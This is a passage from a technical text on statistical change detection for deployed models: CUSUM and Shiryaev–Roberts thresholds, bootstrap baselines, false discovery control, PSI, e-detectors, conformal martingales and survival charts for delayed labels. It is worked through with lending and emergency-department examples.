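Suppose a false alarm costs the lender $5,000 in staff time, and the approval rate really falls to 55% once a year. After such a fall, one applicant in 20 is declined who would otherwise have been approved. If each of these applicants would have earned the lender $200 in profit, each decision made between the fall and the alarm costs $10 on average. The best ARL is then 5,000 × 0.00515 × 365,000/10, or about 940,000 decisions, which is one false alarm every two years and seven months. The accurate formula gives a threshold of about 8.4 for this ARL.

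The lender needs only a rough estimate of these costs. Choosing an ARL ten times too long adds about $2,700 a year to the total cost. Choosing one ten times too short adds about $13,000, because false alarms become much more frequent while the delay barely shrinks. A lender that is unsure of its costs should therefore lean towards a longer ARL.

The formula assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. If staff take alarms less seriously after a run of false ones, each false alarm does more harm when they are frequent, and the best ARL is longer than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to delay. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by H. Vincent Poor for harm that compounds, where each further observation of delay does β times as much harm as the one before. The best chart is then a CUSUM with log β added to every score. If a fault's harm doubled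 every day, the lender would add 0.0007 to each score, which is small next to the average score of −0.0051 in normal times.

### Baselines estimated from little data

All these thresholds are calculated for a known baseline. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated CUSUM charts, estimating each baseline from 50 past observations and setting each threshold to give an ARL of 100. Only about half of the charts reached that ARL, and more than 20% had a true ARL below 50. The true ARLs still varied substantially with 1,000 past observations.

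Gandy and Kvaløy show that choosing the threshold so that the ARL is right on average over all possible baselines shortens ARLs that are already too short. A few baselines happen to produce enormous ARLs, which pull up the average, so this correction lowers the threshold and more charts end up with short ARLs. An organisation has only one baseline and may use it for years, so it doesn't benefit from the long ARLs that other baselines would have produced.

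Their alternative is to choose a threshold that gives at least the target ARL for, say, 90% of baselines. It uses the *bootstrap*, which imitates fresh data by resampling the data already collected:

1. Estimate the baseline from the past data, and find the threshold it implies for the target ARL.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the past data, with replacement, and estimate the baseline again.
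3. Treat the original data as the truth. Compare the threshold that the new estimate implies with the threshold that a chart using this estimate would really need, and record the shortfall.
4. Repeat this many times, and raise the first threshold by an amount that covers the shortfall in 90% of the repeats.

In simulations with 50 past observations, the adjusted thresholds reached the target in 87% to 90% of cases when the calculation used logarithms of the thresholds, and detection took only slightly longer. The version that resamples the data directly also worked well for skewed data, especially with 500 past observations, but a version that assumed a normal distribution did not. For risk-adjusted charts, the method resamples whole records so that each person's outcome stays with their characteristics.

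The lender can allow for error in its baseline with little extra delay. Its thirty-day baseline has a standard error of 0.28 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 8 to about 9 would give it 90% confidence in an ARL of at least 640,000 decisions, and would add about 190 decisions to the delay, or less than five hours. For the small lender, thirty days provide only 1,500 decisions and the standard error is 1.3 points. If it sets its threshold at 4.5, aiming for one false alarm a year, there is a one-in-ten chance that false alarms will come every 11 weeks or more often. It would do better to collect a longer baseline before relying on the chart.

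### Simulating the threshold

When a chart is too complicated for the formulas, the team can set its threshold by simulation. The team generates many data streams without a change, runs the chart on each, and adjusts the threshold until false alarms are as rare as it wants. Halme and Koivunen used 5,000 simulations to set the thresholds this way in their comparison of four methods.

Simulating each stream until its first false alarm is slow if the ARL is several years. It is faster to simulate a short period and use the exponential approximation. If 8% of simulated streams raise an alarm within 30 days, the ARL is about −30/ln(0.92), or 360 days. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the simulated streams resemble real ones. Drawing independent days from a normal distribution would repeat the department's mistake of ignoring correlation, so resampling whole weeks of real baseline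 data is usually safer.

Martin and colleagues control the probability of at least one false alarm in any window of a chosen length, such as the next 14 days. They call this probability the *sequential family-wise error rate*. They developed the method for monitoring psychiatric patients through their smartphones, because a clinician can more easily say how many false alarms are tolerable in a fortnight than choose an ARL. Each day, the method tests whether a change occurred on each of the previous seven days and keeps the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed). To set the cut-off, they simulate 1,000 streams without a change, record the smallest p-value in each window, and choose the cut-off so that only the permitted share of these p-values fall below it.

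The next table gives their results for streams of one measurement, a 14-day window and a target of 10%. The Bonferroni rule divides the 10% by 14, and the Šidák rule is a slightly less strict version of it. The last column gives results for streams whose mean rises by one standard deviation at the start of the window.

| Rule | Windows with a false alarm | Windows in which the rule detects the rise |
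|---|---|---|
| Simulated cut-off | 11% | 45% |
| 5% test every day | 31% | 64% |
| Bonferroni | 6% | 37% |
| Šidák | 6% | 37% |

Independent daily tests at 5% would produce a false alarm in 51% of 14-day windows. The rate here is 31% because neighbouring days share most of their data, so false alarms tend to cluster. For the same reason, Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. The simulated cut-off corrects this but doesn't improve the test itself. A Bonferroni rule with a 20% target had the same false alarm rate (11%) and detection rate (45%) as the simulated cut-off.

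The results for seven-day windows are harder to accept. With a target of 10%, the simulated cut-off produced fewer false alarms than the daily 5% test (8% against 18%) but more detections (52% against 49%). If the two rules differ only in the cut-off they apply to the same p-values, the stricter rule cannot detect more changes.

Martin and colleagues also applied the method to recorded smartphone data from 40 adolescents and young adults, with a target false-alarm rate of 20% per week. It flagged 86 changes in 34 of them. At that rate, the method would raise an alarm about once a month even on a stream with no changes, and there is no independent record of which flagged changes were real.

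### Spending a fixed error budget

Any chart with a finite ARL will eventually raise a false alarm. Some organisations want to limit the chance of even one false alarm while the model is in use, for instance because an alarm takes the model out of service.

If the model has a fixed life, the bound of m/A is enough to set the threshold. To keep the probability of a false alarm below 5% over a year, the lender can set A to 365,000/0.05, which makes h 15.8. The delay is then about 3.1 days, compared with 2.5 days for the threshold that guarantees an ARL of one year.

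If the model has no planned end date, the team can divide the allowed false-alarm probability, α, over all possible changepoints. Saha and Ramdas multiply the likelihood ratio for each possible changepoint by a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. The method raises an alarm when the weighted sum reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α however long monitoring continues. The weights have to shrink over time, so a later change needs more evidence. The extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

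*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives a changepoint at position j the weight 1/(j(j + 1)). With α at 5% and a change after one year, the lender would need about 5.6 days to detect a fall to 55%. The lender can shorten this delay by allowing changepoints only at the start of each day, so that j is 366 instead of 365,001. The delay is then about 2.9 days, plus the wait until the next day begins. If the change came after ten years, the delay would be 3.8 days. Feng and colleagues use another kind of schedule, which changes the chart's limits over time.

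### Many streams and subgroups

A chart of overall approvals can miss a fault that affects only some applicants. Suppose the lender makes 50 decisions a day in each of 20 regions. If approvals fall to 55% in one region, the overall rate falls only to 59.75%, and the CUSUM for the whole lender keeps drifting back to zero. The lender therefore needs a chart for each region as well.

Twenty regional charts, each with an ARL of 500 days, together produce about 15 false alarms a year. To reduce the total to one a year, each chart needs an ARL of 20 years, or 365,000 decisions. By the accurate formula, this raises its threshold from 4.5 to 7.4 and the time to detect a fall to 55% in that region from 14 days to 25. The overall chart takes 1.3 days to detect a fall that affects every region, so it complements the regional charts.

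Limiting the number of false alarms may be stricter than necessary. A team that investigates many alarms may care more about the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that any method with a finite ARL, however long, has a worst-case FDR of 100%. This is because if nothing has changed and the team reports at the first alarm, every change it reports is false.

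Limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) at each fixed date doesn't limit it at the date of the first alarm, because that date depends on the data. In simulations of 100 streams with no change, a method that limits the FDR to 5% at any fixed date raised at least one false alarm in 91% of runs.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error divided by the expected monitoring time, which they call *error over patience*. With a limit of α, a team that expects to monitor for B periods has an FDR of at most αB, even if it decides when to report by looking at the data. Their method computes a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each of K streams, finds the largest r for which at least r of the statistics have reached K/(αr), and reports the r streams with the highest values. The threshold therefore falls as more streams show strong evidence. If five of the lender's 20 regions fail together, the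 threshold for each is a fifth of what it would be if one failed alone, which shortens the detection delay by about 310 decisions per region, or six days.

They compared this with two simpler rules on 100 simulated streams over 400 observations. Changes raised a stream's mean by half a standard deviation.

| Rule | Threshold | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changes | Observations to identify 80% of 10 changed streams | Observations to identify 80% of 50 changed streams |
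|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for the number of streams | 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Same higher threshold for all | 800,000 | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Error over patience, FDR version | 800,000/r | 3% | 85 | 77 |

Without adjustment, a false alarm was almost certain. The FDR version kept false alarms as rare as the fixed higher threshold did and detected changes faster, particularly when half of the streams had changed. The simulated streams were independent and the size of the change was known, which favours all three rules. The guarantee does not require independent streams if each statistic stays valid given the data from all the others. This matters because subgroups such as women and applicants under 30 overlap.

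### The population stability index

Many teams skip these calculations and use a conventional cut-off. In credit scoring, the usual measure of change is the *population stability index* (PSI). The analyst sorts a variable, such as income, into bins and compares the share of people in each bin with the baseline:

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i/p_i),

where p_i is the baseline share of bin i and q_i is its current share. Common rules of thumb treat a PSI above 0.2 or 0.25 as a substantial change.

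*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the main objection to these rules, that they ignore the number of people and bins. Even if nothing has changed, the shares in a small batch differ from the baseline by chance. Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo showed that a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution. If the baseline sample is much larger than the batch, the average PSI without any change is about the number of bins minus one, divided by the batch size. With ten bins and 50 people this is 0.18, which is already close to the cut-off.

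In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured the effect on a public income data set with 14 variables. He drew a batch from unchanged data on each of 30 days, applied a cut-off of 0.2 with ten bins, and repeated the experiment five times.

| Batch size | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of days with a false alarm, out of 30 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

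The chi-square approximation explains the result for batches of 50, but not all of the other results. For batches of 100, it predicts a false alarm in at least one of 14 independent variables on about seven days, compared with the 29 observed. Bins with very few people may explain the difference, because the logarithm becomes very large when a bin is almost empty.

Singh also evaluated three statistical tests, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. He ran each at the 5% level and again with a Bonferroni correction for the 14 variables. He writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but in his tables the corrected and uncorrected results are identical for all three tests at all ten batch sizes. He also gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. A single 5% test should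 raise a false alarm on about 1.5 of 30 days, but the uncorrected tests averaged between 0 and 0.6. Both sets of runs may have used a stricter level, which would fit these low counts. The study is therefore good evidence about the PSI in small batches, but it can't be used to judge the effect of the correction.

With large batches, the conventional cut-off of 0.2 has the opposite fault and can miss real changes. For the lender's approvals, which have only two bins, the PSI equals the mean evidence per decision after the change plus the average amount by which the scores fall before it. A fall in the approval rate from 60% to 55% gives a PSI of 0.01, a twentieth of the cut-off. The rate would have to fall to about 38% for the PSI to reach 0.2.

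The chi-square distribution gives a better cut-off. For one variable in ten bins, checked daily, a cut-off of about 25 divided by the batch size gives about one false alarm a year. This is 0.025 for the lender's 1,000 applications a day and 0.5 for the small lender's 50. But a daily PSI, like any test that looks at one day at a time, is slow to detect a small lasting change.

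## Thresholds that hold without a model of normal data

The thresholds described so far are only as reliable as the team's model of normal data. For tests based on betting, the team instead states a limit, such as "the mean wait is no more than 50 minutes", and the false alarm guarantee holds for every distribution that satisfies it.

### Betting against the limit

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the emergency department's mean wait exceeds 50 minutes, the longest mean that the department will tolerate. Before learning each patient's wait, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth. A wait of x minutes then multiplies that wealth by

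1 + λ(x/50 − 1).

With λ = 0.1, the gambler loses 6% on a wait of 20 minutes and gains 38% on a wait of 240 minutes. Waits cannot be negative, so the gambler never loses more than the stake. Shin and colleagues use this bet for outcomes between 0 and 1, where the upper bound lets the gambler bet on a fall in the mean as well as a rise.

If the expected wait is at most 50 minutes, the multiplier averages at most 1, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds $1. *Ville's inequality*, a theorem from 1939, limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/δ dollars to at most δ. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than 5%, a gambler who stopped there would have expected wealth of more than $1, which is impossible. A team that raises an alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks.

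The test requires every patient's expected wait, given everything that has happened so far, to be at most 50 minutes. The waits don't have to be independent or follow a constant distribution. A busy evening breaks the 50-minute condition even when the yearly mean is 46, and so does a queue, because a patient who arrives just after someone with a long wait will probably wait a long time too. The department can replace 50 with a limit that depends on the hour and the length of the queue, provided it sets the limit before each wait begins. But it then needs a good forecast of ordinary waits, which is part of the modelling that the test was meant to avoid. The method suits the lender's decisions better, because one applicant's result is of little use in predicting the next.

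### From a bet to an e-detector

For yes-or-no outcomes, the bet can use the same ratios as a CUSUM. If the lender's gambler bets against "the decline rate is at most 40%" with λ = 1/12, a decline multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and an approval by 0.917. The lender's CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these two ratios. A single gambler's wealth is therefore too close to zero after a normal year for a new fault to show up quickly, and a CUSUM without restarts has the same problem.

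Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new gambler, with a new dollar, at every observation. If L_t is the multiplier for observation t, there are two simple ways to combine the gamblers' wealth, both starting from M_0 = 0:

- Shiryaev–Roberts style, the total wealth: M_t = L_t(M_(t−1) + 1)
- CUSUM style, the wealth of the richest gambler: M_t = L_t max(M_(t−1), 1)

Both are *e-detectors*, statistics whose expected value at any stopping time, while nothing has changed, is at most the expected time elapsed. The total qualifies because T gamblers have put in T dollars by time T, and none can expect a profit. The richest gambler's wealth also qualifies because it never exceeds the total.

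The team raises an alarm at the first time T when M reaches 1/α. The guarantee takes two lines to prove:

1. At the alarm, M_T is at least 1/α, so E∞[M_T] ≥ 1/α.
2. M is an e-detector, so E∞[M_T] ≤ E∞[T], which is the ARL.

The ARL is therefore at least 1/α. The same argument gives the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold in the section on Bayesian methods, where the multiplier was a likelihood ratio for two known distributions. Here the multiplier can be anything non-negative whose average is at most 1 under everything the team regards as normal.

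The total always reaches a given alarm threshold at least as early as the richest gambler's wealth does. In the extreme case where nobody ever bets, the total grows by $1 per observation and reaches 1/α after 1/α observations, while the richest gambler still has only $1. A team that knows the normal distribution can lower the CUSUM-style threshold to compensate. For teams that don't know it, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version.

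### Changes of unknown size

The best stake depends on the size of the change. With a small stake, the e-detector grows too slowly after a large change, and a large stake can make it shrink after a small one. The team can run several e-detectors with different stakes and average them, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. Taking the highest instead would generally break the guarantee.

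The average of ten e-detectors is at least a tenth of the largest one, so averaging loses at most ln 10 = 2.3 units of evidence. For the lender's fall from 60% to 55%, making up that loss takes about 450 more decisions, or less than half a day. Shin and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses the stakes and their weights from the range of changes the team considers plausible. If the team can't give a range, another version slowly adds smaller stakes as monitoring continues.

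They applied the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers, with a mean points difference of −1 or worse as the baseline. Their only other assumption about the scores was that no team wins by more than 80 points. The threshold guaranteed an ARL of 1,000 games, or more than 12 regular seasons, and the algorithm used 190 stakes. The Shiryaev–Roberts version raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned. The CUSUM version, with the same threshold, raised its alarm almost 11 months later. This example uses one historical record with a well-known improvement, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure the method's reliability.

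### The price in delay

The guarantee need not delay detection much. The next table compares three charts for the lender's fall from 60% to 55%, each allowing at most one false alarm a year. The e-detectors use the best stake, and their delays come from the same kind of random-walk approximation as before.

| Chart | How the lender sets the threshold | Delay at 1,000 decisions a day | Delay at 50 a day |
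|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Accurate formula for a known baseline | 1.3 days | 14 days |
| Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector | 1/α | 1.4 days | 16 days |
| CUSUM e-detector | 1/α | 2.5 days | 38 days |

The Shiryaev–Roberts version loses little because its guarantee is almost exact when the approval rate is 60%: the total only slightly overshoots the threshold.

A wider definition of normal lengthens the delay. If the lender treats any approval rate of 59% or more as normal, each decision after a fall to 55% provides 0.0033 units of evidence instead of 0.0051. The Shiryaev–Roberts delays rise to about 2.0 and 22 days.

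Shin and colleagues also simulated a yes-or-no stream whose rate rose from 50% to 60%, with a target ARL of 500. The worst average delay was 91 observations for a CUSUM built for the true rates and 124 for a GLR chart. Both used exact thresholds found by simulation. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector was designed only for a new rate somewhere between 51% and 99%, and used the threshold of 500 without simulation. It still did well overall, and was often faster than the CUSUM when the change came late.

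Yes-or-no outcomes are a favourable case, because the mean determines the whole distribution. For measurements, the loss of speed from doing without a model depends on how the team records them. Suppose the department bets on its daily means, with a limit of 46 minutes, and waits rise to 52. Even staking everything multiplies the wealth by only about 52/46 = 1.13 a day, or 0.12 units of evidence. A CUSUM that correctly assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 minutes gains 0.5 units a day, so it is about four times as fast. The bet is slower because it has to allow for days with a mean wait of zero, which never happen.

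Betting on individual patients removes most of this disadvantage. If 100 patients arrive each day and their waits are independent with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the daily means have the same spread as before. The best stake is then about 8%, and the gambler gains roughly 0.5 units a day.

### Testing for harm instead of change

An alarm about the mean wait or the approval rate may concern a change that does no damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test directly for a harmful shift. In Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, the monitored quantity is the model's *risk*, its average loss per case, where the loss might be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The method works in three steps:

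1. From labelled validation data, compute an upper bound U on the risk before deployment.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound L_t on the risk in use.
3. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + ε, where ε is the increase that the team will tolerate.

The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously. A betting test can supply such a bound. A hypothetical gambler bets against each possible value of the risk, and winning enough money rules that value out. The bound is the lowest value not yet ruled out. If each of the two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

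Suppose the department's model misjudges the urgency of 10% of 1,000 validation patients, and the upper bound on its error rate is 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, an alarm requires strong evidence that the error rate now exceeds 17.5%. The small validation sample in effect raises the tolerance from 5 points to 7.5.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points of error. Blurring the images or drawing zigzags over them didn't consistently raise an alarm. Shifting the digits did, although that is arguably the least harmful of these changes to the human eye. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs and monitored how often a set of suggested labels included the right one. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the densest fog was consistently harmful. A test for any change in the images could have raised an alarm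 in all these cases.

If the risk drifts, the method tests the average risk since deployment, which responds slowly to a fault that starts late. If the error rate is 10% for a year and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another year to pass 15%, even when the risk is known perfectly. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This guarantees an ARL of at least 1/δ, where δ is each test's false alarm probability, but the computation grows with the square of the number of observations. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) offers another test for the same kind of harm, and its expected delay is shorter when the risk increases more.

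In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test the stricter condition that the expected loss stays below a fixed limit at every moment. They assume that the loss is bounded, but nothing about how the data shift. They run one gambler for each possible setting of the model, such as the score above which the department flags a patient as urgent, and drop a setting once its gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. They tested this on outlier detection and on predicting sets of labels. The guarantee covers each setting separately, so with 20 safe settings and δ = 5%, the department could wrongly drop one on average. Each gambler also starts only once, so a long good period can delay the detection of a later fault.

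*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) tests for harm without betting. The method fits a smooth curve to recent quality measurements and raises an alarm when the curve differs from the baseline by more than a tolerance Δ plus a margin for random error. The margin allows for correlation between measurements, which the betting tests handle only through the limit. Unexplained improvements can also trigger the alarm.

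However, Heinrichs's guarantee holds only as the number of measurements per period grows, and it assumes that quality changes smoothly and that correlations fade over time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* reports simulations with correlated errors and zero tolerance, where the share of streams with an alarm fell from 20.4% with 40 measurements per period to 9.5% with 200. These were probably false alarms, because more data would have made a real change easier to detect. A team with few measurements should check the false alarm rate by simulation.

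All these tests of risk need labels, although *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses predictions in place of some of them.

### When the normal level is unknown

An e-detector still needs a limit that separates normal from abnormal, but Saha and Ramdas's method does not. It runs a Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector for every possible approval rate, each testing the claim that the rate has been at that value all along. It raises an alarm only when even the smallest e-detector value reaches the threshold, which means no constant rate fits the data. After a fall from 60% to 55%, for example, the new decisions are evidence against a constant 60%, and the old ones are evidence against a constant 55%.

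The method therefore needs enough data from before the change. Saha and Ramdas prove that the same is true of any method that is given neither rate and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the lender sets that limit at 5% and the fall comes after only 100 decisions, their formula gives at most a 40% chance of ever detecting it.

In their simulations, the mean of a normal stream rose after 500 observations, and the guaranteed ARL was 1,000. For a rise of one standard deviation, the average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method based on repeated confidence intervals and 13.8 for the theoretical benchmark with a known baseline. For a rise of two standard deviations, the average delays were 5.2, 6.3 and 3.5 observations, respectively.

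The extra delay was longer in a yes-or-no stream whose rate rose from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations. With a threshold of 100,000, a simplified and more cautious version of the method had a median delay of 314 observations, compared with a benchmark of 132. Most of the gap arose because the method had to learn the old rate from the stream.

### Conformal martingales

A *conformal martingale* also works without a stated normal level, by betting on ranks. The team scores each case by how badly the model's prediction missed, and ranks each new case among the earlier ones. The new case's p-value is the share of cases so far, including itself, that score at least as high as it does, with ties broken at random. If the cases are equally likely to arrive in any order, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

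When the gambler bets on small p-values, each case multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p, so a case near the top of the ranking, with p = 0.02, multiplies it by 1.48. The multiplier averages 1 when nothing has changed, so Ville's inequality applies. The weakness is that any change in the scores can raise an alarm, even an improvement.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to ignore mild changes in which patients arrive. If the department starts to see more young patients, a second martingale, computed only from inputs, detects the change. The main martingale then gives more weight to earlier young patients when it ranks new cases. It raises an alarm if the link between inputs and outcomes has changed, or if the new patients differ too much from the old for reweighting to work. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests that the link has changed.

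In one test, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in a US survey of medical spending after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's 90% prediction intervals continued to contain the true value at least 90% of the time, so the change was harmless. The ordinary martingale raised alarms on average, but the weighted one did not.

They also compared detection delays after harmful changes in the link between inputs and outcomes. The next table gives the average delay in cases over 200 runs. In the first two columns of results, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%, and in the last two, the ARL is 20,000.

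| Data | Weighted martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas | Weighted martingale, Shiryaev–Roberts version | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was three to five times as fast in the first comparison. In the second, Prinster and colleagues describe it as significantly faster, but there was no real difference on the bike-sharing data. Some of the martingale's speed comes from its easier task, since it responds to any change in the size of the errors, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test responds only when the intervals miss the true value too often.

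The weighted method's guarantee holds only if the weights are correct, but in practice a classifier has to estimate them, and a poor estimate can cause an alarm by itself. Prinster and colleagues corrected their general theorem, which in early versions lacked a condition on how new data may depend on the order of past data. The correction doesn't affect their experiments.

Reweighting can also hide a drop in how useful the predictions are to the department. If harder cases arrive, the method can keep its intervals reliable by widening them, without raising an alarm. The department should therefore chart the width of the intervals as well.

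## Labels that arrive late or never

Testing a model's error rate directly requires labels. The lender learns only after 90 days whether a loan has defaulted, and it never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. The time between a decision and its label is the *label delay*. Labels are *selective* when only some cases have them because the decision determines whose outcome anyone sees. The emergency department gets a label only when a senior clinician spends time reviewing a case, which usually establishes how urgent the patient was.

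### A default rate that takes 90 days to learn

Suppose 5% of the lender's 600 daily loans normally default, and a fault raises the rate to 6.5%. A CUSUM for this change keeps a running total, adding 0.262 for each default and subtracting 0.016 for each repaid loan, so each loan made after the change raises the total by 0.0022 on average. To guarantee at most one false alarm a year, the lender sets the threshold at ln 219,000 = 12.3. The total reaches the threshold after about 5,700 loans, or nine days of lending. But the first of those loans is not labeled until day 90, so the alarm comes around day 99.

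Accepting one false alarm a month lowers the threshold to 9.8 and saves about two days. Using the accurate formula for the ARL instead of the cautious bound saves about five days. Even a test that needed only a single loan could not raise an alarm before day 90, so the label delay matters far more here than the threshold. The fault adds nine defaults for every day of lending, or about 890 by day 99, and the looser threshold would prevent fewer than 20 of them.

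The delay also means that staff responding to an alarm need to look for the cause among changes made three months earlier, not last week. If they repair the fault on day 99, loans made before the repair will keep producing bad labels until day 189.

A label delay of ninety days is fairly short. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

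### Counting defaults as they happen

Some borrowers default in the second week, and the lender can use that information before day 90. But it can't simply calculate the default rate from the labels it has so far. If it records defaults immediately and repayments on day 90, every labelled loan younger than 90 days is a default.

A *survival-time chart* solves this by comparing the defaults so far with the number to be expected from loans of those ages. Biswas and Kalbfleisch (2008), in *A risk‐adjusted CUSUM in continuous time based on the Cox model*, developed such a chart for monitoring organ transplant centres. In the notation of Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, its value at time t is

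max over s of [θN(s,t) − (e^θ − 1)Λ(s,t)],

where N(s,t) is the number of defaults between times s and t, and Λ(s,t) is the number expected in normal conditions from the loans then outstanding. The team chooses e^θ, the *hazard ratio*, which is the factor by which it expects the default risk to rise at every age. With a ratio of 1.3, each default adds 0.262 and each expected default subtracts 0.3. The maximum over s restarts the total at zero, as in an ordinary CUSUM.

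Biswas and Kalbfleisch's chart tests for a change that affects everyone under observation at once, such as a recession that hits all of the lender's current borrowers. A faulty model release affects only new loans, so the older loans dilute the evidence. Gomon and colleagues' chart, the CGR-CUSUM, instead tests for a change that begins with a particular new case, and it leaves out everyone who entered earlier.

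The next table gives the approximate number of days from the change to the alarm for each of the lender's approaches, ignoring random variation. The figures are based on defaults spread evenly over the 90 days and a 30% rise in risk. Every chart uses a threshold of 12.3. The third chart follows the CGR-CUSUM design but uses the known ratio of 1.3.

| Chart | Change affects new loans only | Change affects all current loans |
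|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no CUSUM, labels at 90 days | 99 | 73 |
| Survival-time chart for all current loans | 74 | 10 |
| Survival-time chart for loans made since a given date | 42 | 29 |

Using partial follow-up more than halves the delay in detecting a faulty release, which no adjustment of the threshold could do. The lender could run both survival-time charts, because it doesn't know which kind of change will occur.

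The gain comes mainly from not waiting, rather than from knowing the exact dates of default. In *Risk-adjusted monitoring of survival times*, Sego, Reynolds and Woodall (2009) compared a chart of survival times with a yes-or-no chart on heart surgery data. The survival-time chart detected a sudden fall in the odds of death more efficiently, especially when the share of patients with no recorded death was not too high. But Grigg (2018) points out in *The STRAND Chart* that it also has to wait for a fixed follow-up period to end. Because 95% of loans end without a default, the lender would probably gain little from the dates alone.

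Grigg also describes a drawback of updating the chart at once. Patients don't die in the order they had surgery, so deaths from a bad week of operations are scattered on the chart among deaths from other weeks. To address this, Matthew Keefe and colleagues move each failure back to the date of treatment and redraw the chart. Their method counts all other patients as survivors for the time being, which makes it slower than a chart that uses those patients' partial follow-up. Stefan Steiner and Mark Jones instead give recent patients more weight, which loses information about older ones.

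Survival-time charts depend on a model of when failures normally happen. If the lender lets new borrowers skip their first monthly payment, defaults will come later and the chart will show this as an improvement. Some borrowers also repay their loans early and can then no longer default. *Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models* (Begun, Kulinskaya and MacGregor, 2019) deals with a similar complication in hip implants, because a patient who dies can no longer need the implant replaced. The paper models both death and replacement, and uses the bootstrap to adjust the alarm threshold.

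A poorly chosen hazard ratio can also make a chart less effective. Gomon and colleagues simulated hospitals whose true failure rate was 1.4 times normal. Biswas and Kalbfleisch's chart beat a simpler version of the CGR-CUSUM when the chart's ratio was set to 1.4, but did worse when it was set to 1.8. The CGR-CUSUM estimates the ratio from the data, which makes it unstable when failures are rare. On Dutch hip-replacement records from 97 hospitals, an implant that failed within a day or two of surgery almost always set off an alarm until the researchers capped the estimated ratio at 6. On the same records, the yes-or-no CUSUM raised alarms about a year later than the survival-time charts because it waited a year for each label.

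Faster charts may also raise alarms about different hospitals. In *Inspecting the quality of care*, Gomon, Sijmons and colleagues (2023) compared four methods on 25,367 colorectal cancer operations at 71 Dutch hospitals. The yes-or-no methods used deaths within 90 days, which averaged 2.4%. Together, the methods flagged 11 hospitals for deaths, but all four agreed on only two. Biswas and Kalbfleisch's chart flagged four hospitals. The yes-or-no CUSUM also flagged these four, but later for three of them. The CGR-CUSUM flagged three hospitals that no other method did. For length of stay, the survival-time methods flagged more than half of all hospitals, too many to give inspectors much help in deciding where to go first.

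### Proxies for the final result

A *proxy* is an earlier measurement that stands in for the label. For the lender, an obvious one is whether a borrower misses the first payment, on day 30. Suppose 8% of borrowers normally miss it, and 40% of those go on to default, compared with about 2% of everyone else. If the fault raises the default rate to 6.5% by bringing in more borrowers who miss the first payment, about 12% will now miss it. A CUSUM with the same threshold can detect that increase from two days of loans, so the alarm comes around day 32.

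The proxy works only while its relationship to the label stays the same. If the additional defaulters all make their first payment and fail later, the share of missed payments stays at 8% and the lender doesn't detect the increase in defaults until day 99. A bank outage that delays payments for a day can cause a false alarm. The lender should therefore check the 40% and 2% against final labels as they arrive, although this check comes 90 days late.

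The lender can also extrapolate from early defaults. If a third of all defaults normally appear by day 30, then 100 defaults among 6,000 loans of that age imply 300 in the end, or 5%. If the collections team starts to record defaults sooner, so that half appear by day 30, the lender will see 150 and predict 7.5%, although the true rate is still 5%. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, identifies this weakness and adds that early labels may not be typical of later ones. Customers report some frauds quickly because they are easy to spot, while others take months to surface.

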